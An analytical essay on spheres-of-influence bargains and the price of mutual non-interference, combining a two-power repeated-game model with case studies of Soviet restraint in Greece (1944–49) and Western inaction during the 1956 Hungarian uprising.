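# Mutual non-interference as the price of dividing the world into spheres of influence

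## What a spheres-of-influence bargain is and what rivals give up in it

A sphere of influence is a region where one outside power claims a deciding say and other great powers in practice accept that claim. Diplomats already used the term in the 1870s, when Britain and Russia negotiated over Central Asia, and the colonial powers that met in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 formally recognized the idea. Most people now associate it with the Cold War, when the Soviet Union dominated Eastern Europe and the United States dominated Latin America. Walt (2026), in *What Spheres of Influence Are—and Aren’t*, announced the return of the concept, which he regards as one of the most misunderstood in international politics.

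Rivals have a spheres-of-influence bargain when they respect each other's spheres, whether by written agreement or only in practice. The bargain lowers the risk of war between them, but each gives up, among other things, the freedom to help people who resist inside the other's sphere. These people may be dissidents, who openly oppose the rulers of a state that does not permit opposition, or crowds in revolt. They belong to the dependent population, the people who live in a sphere and did not choose the power that dominates it. A power that decides not to support those who resist, for whatever reason, practises abstention.

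The sociologist Etzioni (2015) wrote in *Spheres of Influence* that during the Cold War the West kept away from the uprisings in Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia because those countries lay in the Soviet sphere. In his account, this helped to avoid a major confrontation but failed to promote human rights and democracy there. The West's restraint alone does not show that there was a bargain, since a government can stay away from an uprising without having agreed to do so.

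### Written bargains and tacit ones

The standard study is *Unspoken Rules and Superpower Dominance* (1983) by Paul Keal of the Australian National University. Hast (2012), in *Beyond the Pejorative*, a dissertation on the history of the concept, starts from Keal's definition of a sphere of influence as a region where a single external power has a predominant influence that "limits the independence or freedom of action of political entities within it". She compares it with an older definition by Edy Kaufman, which emphasised keeping the rival superpower out. Keal's definition concerns the dominant power's relations with the states beneath it, while Kaufman's concerns its relations with its equals. A spheres-of-influence bargain is made between those equals, and the states beneath them need not take part.

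Etzioni uses "sphere of influence" more narrowly. For him, the dominant power has more control than the leader of a coalition but less than an occupier, and it relies mainly on economic pressure and ideas. He prefers "sphere of dominance" where it rules by force. The distinction is reasonable, but he does not apply it consistently, since he counts Hungary and Czechoslovakia in the Soviet sphere even though Soviet troops invaded both. The wider definition is more useful for asking what rivals owe each other.

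Colonial governments put their bargains in writing. Hast reports the lawyer M. F. Lindley's 1926 classification, in which one kind of sphere rests on a promise by two colonising powers not to acquire sovereign rights in the area allotted to the other. Each power gave up land. Nobody thought the inhabitants had a claim on the other power's help or consulted them. The best-known later example is the secret protocol of 1939, in which Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union divided Eastern Europe.

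After 1945 such documents became awkward, because every state, however small, now counted as sovereign, and two great powers could hardly sign an agreement deciding the fate of a third. Keal argued that tacit understandings took the place of formal agreements. In his account, a tacit understanding grows out of interests that both sides see they share, and it takes shape through what each side does alone, through "the conspicuous absence of certain acts", and through the other's response. The process began with the armies. The Soviet Union stayed out of the affairs of Italy and Greece, and the United States and Britain stayed out of those of Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary. In 1947 President Truman asked Congress for aid to Greece and Turkey against Soviet pressure. Keal read this as Truman both declaring what the United States would defend and resigning himself to Soviet control of the rest.

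The strongest evidence for a tacit understanding comes from two interventions. In 1965 the United States sent troops into the Dominican Republic, and in 1968 the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia. *Contemporary understanding about spheres of influence* (Keal, 1983) pointed out that each claimed special rights within its own sphere, using very similar doctrines, and that Washington denounced the 1968 invasion but acquiesced in it. Observers inferred that each superpower knew what the other would tolerate. Both denied it, but the denials are weak evidence either way, because neither government could admit to such an understanding. The Americans would have been admitting to a practice that violates the equality of sovereign states, and the Soviet government would have been admitting that it was set against the other socialist states while claiming to act in the interests of socialism. By 1983,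 Keal described the case for an understanding as one that people could have made "with some confidence" a decade earlier.

Hedley Bull, a theorist of international order whom Hast also discusses, was more sceptical. He distinguished accepting that a sphere exists from accepting a right to it. The European powers of the nineteenth century took account of the Monroe Doctrine, the American declaration of 1823 that they should stay out of the Western Hemisphere, but they never thought it gave the United States a right to exclude them. Bull said only that the Cold War superpowers behaved as if they were following a rule, one they had not agreed or stated and perhaps did not fully understand. He did not think either gave the other a free hand. This matters for anyone who resists inside a sphere, because without a written text nobody can check whether an act such as a radio broadcast breaks the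 understanding.

Defenders of spheres of influence point to the benefits of the bargain. The political scientists O'Rourke and Shifrinson (2022) find it persuasive that Cold War Europe owed its stability to separate spheres, each managed by its own superpower. They add that American dominance protected the young Latin American republics from recolonisation, so a sphere can also benefit those inside it. But in the chapter *International Order and Spheres of Influence*, Keal treats order between the dominant powers and order inside a sphere as separate matters. Peace between Washington and Moscow therefore did not guarantee order in Budapest.

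### The rule that covers every state

Apart from any rivalry, states also have a legal reason to keep out of each other's affairs, the rule of non-intervention, which politicians more often call non-interference. The usual texts for the rule between states are the Friendly Relations Declaration, which the General Assembly approved in 1970, and the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua*. Article 2(7) of the United Nations Charter, where people tend to look for the rule, instead bars the United Nations itself from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction.

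Nicaragua had brought the case over American support for the contras, rebels fighting its left-wing Sandinista government. The United States refused to take part in the hearings on the merits. The Court found, by twelve votes to three, that by training, arming, equipping, financing and supplying the contras, the United States had broken its duty not to intervene. It acknowledged that the Charter does not spell out this duty, and based it on custom, meaning what states do in the belief that the law requires it. Its evidence included the Declaration of 1970 and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which restates the duty at length.

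Under the Court's test, influence breaks the rule only when a state uses coercion on a matter that the other state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political system or its foreign policy. The judges then asked whether recent practice had created an exception for helping an opposition whose cause seemed especially worthy on political or moral grounds. They found none, because states that gave such help had not claimed a legal right to give it. Even the United States, whose president called the contras "freedom fighters", defended itself in law only by saying that it was protecting Nicaragua's neighbours from attack.

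The rule of non-interference protects repressive governments as well as harmless ones. The argument against exceptions is that a right of intervention would by its nature belong to the most powerful states, as the International Court of Justice observed in a 1949 judgment that it quoted again in 1986.

A spheres-of-influence bargain between two powers protects only the dominant power in each sphere, and only from its rival, whereas the general rule of non-interference protects small states from everyone, including the power that dominates their region. Etzioni concedes that spheres seem at first sight to contradict this rule, since a sphere involves one state intervening in the affairs of others.

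The bargain and the rule of non-intervention also differ on armed help. Under the law as the Court stated it, other states may use force on behalf of a state that has suffered an armed attack, provided that the victim declares itself attacked and asks for help. If the dominant power invades a country in its sphere and that country's government asks for help, the rule of non-intervention does not bar a rival power from sending forces, but the bargain does. Keal, in *Spheres of Influence and International Law*, another chapter of his book, called the legal standing of spheres themselves uncertain.

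### Kinds of outside support

Outside support, meaning help from abroad to people who resist their rulers, can be ranked roughly by how much it demands of the giver and how risky it is. Statements, such as speeches, votes of condemnation and foreign-language broadcasts, demand the least, and their danger lies mostly in what listeners take them to promise. Recognition commits a government further, because a government that treats an opposition body as the lawful authority can no longer deal normally with the rulers it has disowned. Asylum is hard to prevent because it happens on the giver's own soil, but it also takes opponents out of the country where they were active. Money has to reach people inside the country, usually in secret, and if the police find it they can use it to build a treason case. Sanctions put open pressure on the rulers but also hurt the giver's own exporters. Arms make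 the giver a party to killing, and troops may bring it into war with the rival itself.

The ranking is loose, since a trade embargo can hurt a government far more than a few crates of rifles. It is not a ranking by lawfulness either, although the Court's distinctions roughly follow its upper end. The Court held that paying the contras was intervention but not in itself a use of force, while arming and training them did involve the threat or use of force. Neither amounted to an armed attack, which the Court limited to sending regular troops across a border or sending armed bands to fight on a comparable scale. Food and medicine were lawful so long as they went to everyone in need in Nicaragua, not only to the contras and their dependents. The 1985 trade embargo was illegal under a 1956 treaty of friendship between the two countries.

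The rule of non-intervention leaves a government free to speak, broadcast and take in refugees, because none of these coerces anyone. A power that stays silent about its rival's prisoners is therefore going further than the rule requires, and must have some other reason for doing so.

### A model with two powers

A small numerical model shows why two rivals might choose such restraint. Each power dominates a sphere where some people resist its rule, and in each round it either supports the other's dissidents or abstains. A power that supports them gains 1, in prestige or in trouble for the rival, and the rival loses 3. The first number in each cell is power A's payoff, and the second is power B's.

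| | B abstains | B supports |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 0, 0 | −3, +1 |
| **A supports** | +1, −3 | −2, −2 |

If the powers meet only once, both will support. Whatever B does, A gains 1 by supporting (1 instead of 0, or −2 instead of −3), and the same goes for B. Each ends up with −2, although both would get 0 if neither supported. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Repetition can make the bargain worth keeping. Suppose each power gives the next round a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the round after that *w*², and so on, and answers a breach by supporting the other's dissidents from then on. A power that breaks the bargain gets 1 at once and −2 in every later round, a total of 1 − 2*w*/(1 − *w*). A power that keeps it gets 0, so keeping it is at least as good whenever *w* is one third or more. The threshold is the same under a milder threat, in which the offender goes back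 to abstaining and accepts one round of retaliation. The breach is then worth 1 − 3*w*, which is zero or less when *w* is at least one third.

A threshold of one third is low for governments that expect to face each other for decades. It is the gain from support divided by the harm from retaliation, 1 over 3, so a power with a quiet sphere has less reason to keep the bargain. If retaliation would do it no more than 1 in harm, no degree of patience makes abstention worthwhile. Patience makes the bargain possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two powers that each expect the other to go on giving support will both do so, however patient they are.

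The table leaves out the dissidents' own stake, so its eight numbers would be the same even if outside help meant the difference between prison and a free election. Their stake counts only if a power cares about it. If a power values what its support does for them at *v*, mutual support is worth *v* − 2 to it, which beats the 0 of mutual abstention when *v* is more than 2. If *v* is positive but no more than 2, the bargain can still hold but is harder to keep, because the weight *w* that the power must give the next round rises to (1 + *v*)/3. A power that values the dissidents' gain at 1 still abstains if its *w* is two thirds or more, so a government can care about people in the rival's sphere and still leave them alone. All this assumes that support does the dissidents good, and *v* is negative if support only brings on a massacre.

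The table also leaves out war. If a power counts the risk of war from supporting dissidents as a loss of more than 1, it will abstain even if its rival would never retaliate in kind, and even if the rival is supporting dissidents in that power's own sphere. This restraint involves no bargain, but in a year when neither power supports dissidents, outside observers could not tell it from one.

### Four questions for any case

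A power may stay out of its rival's sphere because of a bargain, or only because it is weak or fears war. Under the model, a power keeping a bargain stays out on condition that its rival does the same, so it should complain of breaches as violations of the bargain and change course if they continue. A weak or frightened power stays out whatever its rival does. Documents help where they exist, but the denials over 1965 and 1968 show that the lack of one is weak evidence against a bargain.

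The kind of support withheld matters, because refusing asylum or toning down a statement needs a special explanation, while refusing to send troops to a country that borders a nuclear power does not.

Restraint by only one rival may be prudence or weakness, but it is not much of a bargain. Etzioni thinks the Soviet Union was less scrupulous than the United States, though it mostly kept to economic and ideological means. By his account, the great exception to American restraint was Cuba, which plainly lay in the Soviet sphere and which the United States tried to dislodge by force.

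The effect on a dependent population may be the same whether the outside power stayed away because it had promised to or because it was afraid. Evidence of that effect has to come from what followed inside the country: who went to prison or into exile, who died, and how long the rulers lasted.

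## Stalin and the Greek communists, 1944–1949

In Greece the Soviet Union held back, whereas in the best-known Cold War cases of abstention Western governments stayed out of uprisings in the Soviet sphere. During the Axis occupation the Greek Communist Party had built the country's strongest resistance movement, with a political front, EAM, and an army, ELAS. By late summer 1944, as the Germans prepared to leave, the party was in a position to take power. The government-in-exile under King George II depended on Britain, which wanted to keep Greece in its sphere in the eastern Mediterranean.

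### The percentages note

On 9 October 1944, in Moscow, Winston Churchill proposed to Stalin that they settle their affairs in the Balkans. By the International Churchill Society's account, he jotted some figures on a half-sheet of paper and pushed it across the table, and Stalin ticked it in blue pencil. CVCE's *The division of Europe, according to Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin* lists the figures as 90 per cent Soviet influence in Romania, 90 per cent British influence in Greece, 75 per cent Soviet influence in Bulgaria, and an even split in Hungary and Yugoslavia. The foreign ministers, Anthony Eden and Vyacheslav Molotov, then haggled over the shares and, according to Greece News Portal (2025), raised the Soviet share in Bulgaria and Hungary to 80 per cent.

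Nobody wrote down what 90 per cent of the influence in a country meant. The British in particular were not eager to define it, according to the article *Churchill returns to Moscow*, and Churchill's note never went into formal negotiations. Soviet historians accepted that the note existed but denied that Stalin had agreed to it. Western historians disagree about its importance. David Carlton saw "a clear if informal deal" that gave Churchill a free hand in Greece, while Gabriel Kolko and Geoffrey Roberts thought the note overrated. The blog post *When Stalin and Churchill Divided Europe* quotes Carlton but sides with Kolko and Roberts.

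The dates give the sceptics some support. Baev (2012), using Bulgarian and other archives, shows that Molotov was already treating Greece as a British sphere on 15 August 1944, when he spoke with Georgi Dimitrov, the Bulgarian Communist who had run the Comintern, Moscow's organisation of foreign Communist parties. On 6 October, three days before Churchill produced his note, Moscow advised the Bulgarian government to withdraw its troops from Greek territory without delay.

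But the British offer predated the October note. *The International Dimension of the Greek Civil War* (Iatrides and Rizopoulos 2011, first published in 2000) traces it to May 1944, when the Red Army was about to invade Romania. Eden later wrote that he and Churchill had felt entitled to Soviet support over Greece in return for supporting the Soviets over Romania. Molotov's remark in August may therefore reflect a bargain that both sides already understood, in which case the October note only confirmed it.

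The United States never fully joined the bargain. Roosevelt first warned Churchill against "exclusive spheres", then gave in after Churchill reminded him that Britain had not objected to American predominance in the Western Hemisphere. But Roosevelt approved the arrangement only for the period of military operations. Churchill did not mention this limit in Moscow, and Stalin assumed that Churchill was speaking for the Americans too.

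### Athens in December 1944

British troops reached Athens in mid-October, and a government of national unity took office, with EAM in a minor role. Its leaders soon quarrelled over plans to demobilise ELAS. On 3 December police fired on unarmed EAM demonstrators in central Athens, and ELAS then tried to take the city. For three weeks the small British garrison held little beyond the city centre and the airport. Reinforcements from Italy turned the battle in Britain's favour, and ELAS laid down its arms in early January. Historians still argue about whether the Communists had planned to seize power. Grigoris Farakos, who later led the party, thought they had, while the left-wing historian Newsinger holds that they wanted a place in a parliamentary system.

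During the fighting, the party's envoy Petros Roussos cabled Dimitrov in Moscow to ask for weapons, supplies and moral support. Dimitrov answered that the Greeks "cannot depend on active involvement and assistance from here". Molotov sent word that Moscow supported the struggle even though it remained silent. *Notes of G. Dimitrov on a Phone Call from Stalin* (Dimitrov, 1945) records that Stalin telephoned Dimitrov on 10 January 1945 and cautioned the Yugoslavs against interfering in Greece. At the Yalta conference in February, Stalin told Churchill that he had "no intention of intervening there in any way". Churchill acknowledged in his war memoirs that Stalin had kept strictly to the October agreement and that the main Soviet newspapers had not reproached Britain during the fighting.

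Stalin's silence is better evidence of a bargain than his refusal to send weapons, because Moscow could have published a few hostile articles in *Pravda* at little risk. Fear of the United States cannot explain the silence either, since Washington was itself criticising the British in public, and the head of the US Navy forbade American ships to carry supplies to British forces in Greece until Churchill protested. Stalin could have condemned the British alongside the Americans. Baev suggests that Moscow worried mainly about Western armies advancing in Central Europe and cutting short its own progress westward. That worry gave Stalin a reason to keep the bargain, so it is not evidence against one.

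The Greek Communists knew nothing of the agreement. They kept hoping that Stalin would help once they were close to victory, and in February 1945 they accepted an armistice on terms that left them exposed to their enemies.

### How much help Moscow allowed

Persecution of the left followed the armistice, and the party moved gradually towards open war. Historians often date the start of the war to an attack by former ELAS fighters on a police station in March 1946. John Iatrides argues in *Revolution or Self-Defense?* that the party launched the insurrection on its own initiative, expecting decisive Soviet support. Only weeks earlier, Dimitrov and Molotov had favoured the party taking part in the coming elections, but it boycotted them.

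Soviet aid began small and grew. Nikos Marantzidis's *Η μελέτη του ελληνικού εμφυλίου πολέμου υπό το πρίσμα του ψυχρού πολέμου*, a Greek study of the civil war as part of the Cold War, reports that in November 1945 Molotov told Dimitrov to send the Greek party 100,000 dollars, which Moscow would repay. In October 1946 Mikhail Suslov, a senior Soviet party official, proposed sending money, food and medicine to the guerrillas. Aid from the Communist states was heaviest in 1947, after Truman's appeal to Congress.

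Moscow tried to hide its involvement. The few Soviet radio operators at guerrilla headquarters lived in strict isolation so that nobody would recognise them, while British and American advisers worked openly with the Athens government. Iatrides and Rizopoulos concluded that Stalin did not significantly assist the Greek Communists at any stage. But in *Revolution or Self-Defense?* Iatrides describes large secret shipments that Moscow permitted, which fits the archival evidence better.

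Most of the early help came from Yugoslavia. Its leader, Josip Broz Tito, had not agreed to the percentages note, which split influence over his country equally. He gave the insurgents German-made weapons so that nobody could trace them to Yugoslavia. More than 5,000 people passed through a camp at Boulkes, north-west of Belgrade. Albania also sheltered and trained fighters. Bulgaria supplied food, ammunition and fifteen lorries, and the goods crossed its border at nine points.

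Stalin still had some control over the aid his allies sent, however. Soviet representatives sat in the centre in Yugoslavia that coordinated aid to the Greeks. The Bulgarian government asked Moscow before it sent arms, and when requests mounted in August 1948, Dimitrov cabled Stalin that he had told the Greeks he could do nothing without permission. Yugoslavia had some freedom to ignore a Soviet promise, but Bulgaria had very little, so its deliveries amounted to indirect Soviet aid.

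### What Stalin told the Yugoslavs

On 10 February 1948 Stalin met Yugoslav and Bulgarian leaders in the Kremlin, mainly to scold them for acting without consulting him. Milovan Djilas, one of the Yugoslavs, later became a dissident and published a memoir, *Conversations with Stalin*. In it Stalin says that the Greek uprising "must be stopped, and as quickly as possible", because Britain and the United States would never let anyone break their line of communication in the Mediterranean, "and we have no navy".

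Djilas's account from the time, *Report of Milovan Djilas about a Secret Soviet-Bulgarian-Yugoslav Meeting* (1948), presents Stalin's position as more conditional. In it, Stalin says he has grave doubts about a guerrilla victory, but that the allies should help if there is hope of winning and end the movement if there is not. His position is even more conditional in the Bulgarian records. When the Yugoslav Edvard Kardelj said the next few months would show what chance the guerrillas had, Stalin agreed to wait, adding that he had once doubted the Chinese Communists too and had been wrong.

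Leonid Gibianskii, who compared the Yugoslav, Bulgarian and Soviet records for the Cold War International History Project, found that they broadly agree and that Djilas misremembered several points in his memoir. The familiar story that Stalin simply ordered the rising to stop therefore goes beyond the evidence.

Events after the meeting also contradict it. In May 1948 officials in Sofia discussed new deliveries of light weapons and ammunition. That summer Stalin and Tito split openly, and the East European governments tried to route their aid around Yugoslavia. The Greek party sided with Moscow against Tito, who had been its most generous supplier, and in July 1949 he closed the border to the guerrillas.

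The closure took away a refuge and what remained of the Yugoslav supply line, but the guerrillas were already in desperate trouble. In April one of their leaders, Dimitrios Partsalidis, had complained to Sofia that deliveries had stopped and that some units were starving. Between May and August, the East European countries stopped almost all military aid on the Kremlin's instructions. The army defeated the remaining guerrillas in the mountains along the Albanian border in August.

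### The dead and the refugees

The Hoover Institution, whose account favours the government, cites official figures of 24,235 guerrillas and 16,753 government troops dead, 4,788 troops missing and 4,288 civilians dead. It adds about 5,000 executions, which brings the total to roughly 50,000 deaths, or 55,000 with the missing. Military Wiki, a weaker source, gives an army claim of 38,839 guerrillas killed and a total of 158,000 deaths. That total is suspiciously close to the Hoover Institution's estimate of 150,000 for Greece's whole demographic loss, which includes people who fled. Neither side's figures deserve much trust. For May 1948 the government admitted to 281 of its own dead, while the guerrillas claimed to have killed 2,042.

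Refugee counts are just as patchy. Bulgarian border troops recorded 6,568 arrivals from Greece in 1945, 2,156 in 1946 and 3,283 between March 1947 and June 1948. After the Communists were defeated, tens of thousands of Slavic-speaking Greeks who had sided with them fled to Yugoslavia. Several thousand children also ended up in the Communist states. The Hoover Institution calls this abduction, but *The Greek Civil War in the Czech press* (2015) describes Czechoslovakia as giving asylum to about 4,000 child refugees.

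In December 1949 Stalin advised that any further training of Greek guerrillas should take place far from the border, for instance in Poland or Romania. The following month the other East European governments agreed to take some of the refugees from Bulgaria.

Leftists who stayed in Greece faced long persecution under authoritarian laws. Iatrides and Rizopoulos nevertheless argue that Greece is a stable democracy today largely because the Communists never ruled it. If they are right, Soviet non-intervention badly hurt the insurgents but spared most other Greeks a dictatorship.

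### A promise or a calculation

Stalin's promise to Churchill explains Soviet conduct well in December 1944 but poorly afterwards. From late 1945 Moscow secretly funded opponents of the Greek government, which was in Britain's sphere, and it later approved arms for them. In February 1948 Stalin dismissed the idea of a moral obligation to the guerrillas and said that everything depended on the balance of forces. He mentions no promise to Churchill in either Djilas's report or the Bulgarian passages that accompany it. He tied Soviet restraint to the guerrillas' chances, whereas a bargain would have tied it to the other side's conduct.

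Fear of American power alone doesn't explain Stalin's policy either, since aid to the guerrillas peaked in 1947, when the United States had just committed itself to Greece. The most likely explanation is that Stalin accepted some risk while the guerrillas seemed able to win and stopped when they no longer did. The risk had also grown by 1949, when the Western powers founded NATO in April. Kondis argues in *The termination of the Greek Civil War* that Stalin asked the Greek communists to end their struggle only then, because he feared that the Greek army would occupy Albania.

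In return, the West held back in Romania and Bulgaria. The historian Lloyd Gardner, as summarised by Iatrides and Rizopoulos, argued that Churchill's trade of Romania for Greece set the stage for Communist regimes across East-Central Europe. But the Red Army was already on its way into Romania when Churchill first made the offer, and it had entered Bulgaria a month before he wrote the note, so he was mostly conceding what he could not defend. Stalin gave up more, because his troops stood at the Greek border in the autumn of 1944 and the British force in Athens was small.

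Moscow had kept silent about Athens, but the West did not do the same for the Soviet sphere. London and Washington used their role in the Allied control of Bulgaria to veto its plans for a federation with Yugoslavia. In March 1946 Churchill publicly denounced Communist rule in East-Central Europe. According to *Churchill returns to Moscow*, Stalin must have taken such talk for propaganda after seeing how bluntly Churchill was willing to bargain over spheres of influence.

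By January 1948 British officials no longer acted as though they had an agreement with Moscow to keep. LSE's *Memorandum Russia Committee meeting* (1948) records them discussing the "possible recognition" of a Soviet sphere, and one of them distinguished existing American policy from proposing an agreement to Moscow. They are unlikely to have spoken this way if they thought the 1944 agreement was still in force.

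## The West and the Hungarian uprising of 1956

In October 1956, eight years after British officials had discussed recognising a Soviet sphere, Hungarians rose against Soviet domination, and Western governments had to decide how far to go in helping them. The decision was most awkward for the United States, because Dwight Eisenhower had won the presidency in 1952 after a campaign full of talk about "liberation" for the countries under Soviet control. The theme returned in his 1956 campaign.

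His actual policy was much more modest. According to the Wilson Center's *Looking Back at the Cold War* (2016), the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and defence policy, concluded in December 1953 that only an unacceptable war could end Soviet control of Eastern Europe. In January 1955 it formally adopted gradual reform within the Soviet bloc as its aim. Some of its members, including Vice President Nixon, said privately that they would welcome even violent protests that failed, but the government did not send exile armies or call for insurrections.

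*The 1956 Hungarian Revolution*, a declassified Pentagon study by the historian Ronald Landa, reports that by the summer of 1956 American officials hoped for governments like Tito's in Yugoslavia, Communist but partly independent of Moscow. They wanted "to keep the pot simmering", in Landa's phrase, without letting it boil over. Because they thought a long, violent uprising was impossible, they made no plans for one.

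In a television interview on 21 October, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said that the United States would not send troops into Poland or East Germany to stop the Soviet army from crushing a revolt, because that "would precipitate a full scale world war". Two days later, Eisenhower told a campaign audience that unrest in Eastern Europe would continue until the tyranny there "either dissolves or is expelled". State Department officials thought he had offered only economic aid, though Landa concedes that East Europeans could easily have thought he was offering more.

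### From 23 October to 4 November

Hungarians had the example of Poland. On 19 October Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, flew to Warsaw to confront Władysław Gomułka, the new Polish party chief, while Soviet units advanced on the city. Khrushchev backed down after Gomułka assured him that Poland would remain a loyal ally. On 23 October, students in Budapest marched in solidarity with the Poles. The march grew into a mass demonstration, and fighting broke out after the secret police fired on the crowd.

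Ernő Gerő, the Hungarian party leader, asked Moscow to deploy the Soviet troops already stationed in the country. *Sixty Years On* (Békés, 2016) shows from Soviet records that the Presidium, the ruling body of the Soviet party, was reluctant. Anastas Mikoyan, the member who knew Hungary best, wanted to "let the Hungarians restore order for themselves", but his colleagues overruled him. The force that entered Budapest on 24 October was too weak to end the fighting, and its arrival turned a violent protest into a war against the Soviet army. Imre Nagy, a reforming Communist whom the party had earlier expelled, returned as prime minister.

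American officials knew little of this. Their legation in Budapest lost contact with the outside world for two long stretches of the first week, so they relied on press and radio reports. When the National Security Council met on 26 October, Eisenhower wondered whether Soviet leaders who were losing their empire might start a world war, as Hitler had fought to the end and pulled Europe down with him. Harold Stassen, his disarmament adviser, proposed telling Moscow that the West would accept a neutral Hungary on the model of Austria, which Soviet troops had left the year before. Dulles did not want to make the offer privately. He said the Soviet government could publish it, and the rebels would think that the Americans were dealing with Moscow "behind their backs".

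Dulles put part of Stassen's idea into a speech in Dallas on 27 October, after clearing the passage with Eisenhower. "We do not look upon these nations as potential military allies," he said of the satellite countries. He offered them economic aid without requiring them to adopt any particular form of society.

On 28 October the UN Security Council voted nine to one, with Yugoslavia abstaining, to take up the question of Hungary. The Soviet delegate objected that this was interference in the internal affairs of a sovereign state. The next day Dulles cabled Charles Bohlen, the ambassador in Moscow, instructing him to convey the Dallas passage privately to the Soviet leaders, including Marshal Zhukov, the defence minister. That same day Israel attacked Egypt under a secret plan with Britain and France, which wanted to regain control of the Suez Canal.

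On 30 October the Presidium agreed unanimously to withdraw Soviet troops from Hungary if Nagy's government asked, and approved a declaration promising more equal relations among socialist states. At a reception that evening, Bohlen took Zhukov and Vyacheslav Molotov aside and repeated Dulles's words from memory. Molotov said only that he would look up the speech. Zhukov answered that he found the speech hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's encouragement of the rebels, which he considered interference in Hungary's affairs.

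The Presidium reversed itself the next morning. According to the fragmentary notes of the meeting, Khrushchev argued that the Western powers would take a withdrawal for weakness and go on the offensive: "To Egypt they will then add Hungary." He also said that the Soviet party would not accept a withdrawal. The army needed only three days to prepare. But that same day Moscow published the previous day's conciliatory declaration. Eisenhower welcomed it in a broadcast that evening and repeated that the United States was not looking for military allies in the region.

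On 1 November Dulles told Eisenhower by telephone that the situation in Hungary "has pretty much taken care of itself". The National Security Council, which had planned to discuss Poland and Hungary, spent its meeting on Egypt instead. In Budapest, Nagy could see that new Soviet troops were arriving. János Kádár, a member of his cabinet who went over to the Soviet side, later told the Presidium that the Soviet ambassador, Yuri Andropov, had first said they were railway workers and then called their arrival an ordinary redeployment. Also on 1 November, Nagy took Hungary out of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, declared the country neutral, and asked the United Nations and the four great powers to protect its neutrality.

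Many writers have blamed Nagy's declaration of neutrality for the second Soviet invasion, but the Presidium had decided to invade a day earlier. The Wilson Center essay comes close to blaming the declaration when it says that Moscow crushed the uprising after Nagy's government left the Warsaw Pact. The timing supports Békés's argument in *The 1956 Hungarian Revolution and the Declaration of Neutrality* (2006) that Nagy acted because he already expected an attack.

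At the United Nations, the Americans now slowed the debate they had started. If the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution on Hungary, the question could pass to the General Assembly, where it would compete with Egypt for attention. Britain and France wanted this to happen. Dulles thought it "a mockery" for them to denounce the Soviet Union while they were bombing Egypt. On 3 November the Hungarian delegate reported progress in talks on a Soviet withdrawal, and Henry Cabot Lodge, the American representative, cast the deciding vote against meeting again the next day.

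Late that night KGB officers arrested the Hungarians who were negotiating the withdrawal. The main Soviet attack on Budapest began at about four in the morning of 4 November. The Soviet Union vetoed a resolution calling for its withdrawal. The General Assembly then asked for UN observers, but the new government under Kádár refused to admit them. Organised resistance collapsed within days of the attack.

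### Options that Washington turned down

Robert Amory, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, made the boldest proposal, which was to give Moscow an ultimatum and cut the roads and railways into Hungary with a limited nuclear strike on Lvov and several mountain passes. His superior, Allen Dulles, the secretary of state's brother, sent him to discuss it with the State Department's chief planner, and the proposal apparently went no further. Thirty years later Amory conceded that the idea must look like lunacy.

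Sending arms had more supporters. Insurgents came to the American legation several times to ask for weapons, especially anti-tank guns, and one member of its staff knew of Soviet-made weapons in West Germany that could have hidden where the aid came from. But the assistants to the council's planning board rejected both covert aid to the rebels and a proposal to move American forces as a warning to Moscow. The legation's military attaché asked Washington what to say if the Hungarian government requested military help. His message reached the Pentagon on 2 November, but officials there did not reply because Jacob Beam of the State Department believed that any answer could be misinterpreted.

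The draft paper for the council meeting of 1 November listed a more aggressive course, including recognising the rebels as belligerents or giving them open military support. Another paragraph provided for help to a new Hungarian government. The council put off discussing the paper, and the second invasion came three days later. Roger Ernst, a Pentagon official who told colleagues that he felt "soiled" by American inaction, later thought that approving the paragraph on help in time could have saved "a more sizeable number" of people.

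Washington also withheld formal recognition for a few days. Edward Wailes, the new American minister, arrived in Budapest on 2 November with orders not to present his credentials to Nagy's government. The State Department changed its mind a day later, but its message arrived too late for him to present his credentials before the attack.

Stassen wanted the council to consider withdrawing some American troops from Western Europe if Soviet troops left Hungary. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, feared that Moscow would then demand that all American forces leave Europe. They even opposed the assurance Dulles had already given, because it might reduce American influence over a new Hungarian government. Staff at the embassy in Vienna suggested trading an American withdrawal from Italy for a Soviet withdrawal from Hungary, but the ambassador seems not to have passed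 this on.

Landa thinks a substantial concession offered by 28 or 29 October might have changed the outcome, though he calls this speculation. He blames Eisenhower for the delay. The president turned down Stassen's request for a special council meeting and left the matter for the regular one on 1 November, by which time the Suez crisis had taken precedence.

Békés doubts that any realistic trade would have worked. The political scientist Charles Gati had proposed, like Stassen, an exchange of troop withdrawals, but Békés replies that the Communists stayed in power in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Romania during years when no Soviet troops were stationed there. He says the West would have had to hand over a small NATO country such as Denmark to make Moscow give up Hungary, which no Western government would have considered. His argument is strong against the hope of a free Hungary but weaker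 against a smaller aim, such as a reformed Communist government with fewer prisoners and no second invasion, which the Presidium was considering on 30 October.

America's allies were even more cautious. The British Foreign Office at first opposed taking Hungary to the Security Council, partly because it thought this would encourage Hungarians "to needless self-slaughter". Britain and France also resisted a UN commission of inquiry. They wanted the rule of non-interference to protect their own possessions too, and an inquiry might set a precedent for Cyprus, which Britain ruled, and for Algeria, where France was fighting rebels.

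Others may have given a little armed help. By one account, the Gehlen organisation, a West German intelligence service, gave money and weapons to Hungarian refugees in Austria so that they could go back and fight. Émigré groups also gathered at the border. Austria, anxious to protect its new neutrality, tried to minimise such crossings.

### Radio Free Europe

Those who thought that the West had misled the Hungarians blamed Radio Free Europe above all. This American station broadcast to Eastern Europe in its own languages. Landa cites a later review of 500 of its scripts, which found a few broadcasts that broke the station's guidelines, including at least one that explained how to make Molotov cocktails. Some programmes vilified Nagy while Washington was still waiting to see what he would do. The review found only one that implied Western military intervention. Broadcast on the eve of the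 Soviet attack, it summarised a London newspaper article about American military options, to which an editor added that Western capitals expected a "practical manifestation" of sympathy "at any hour".

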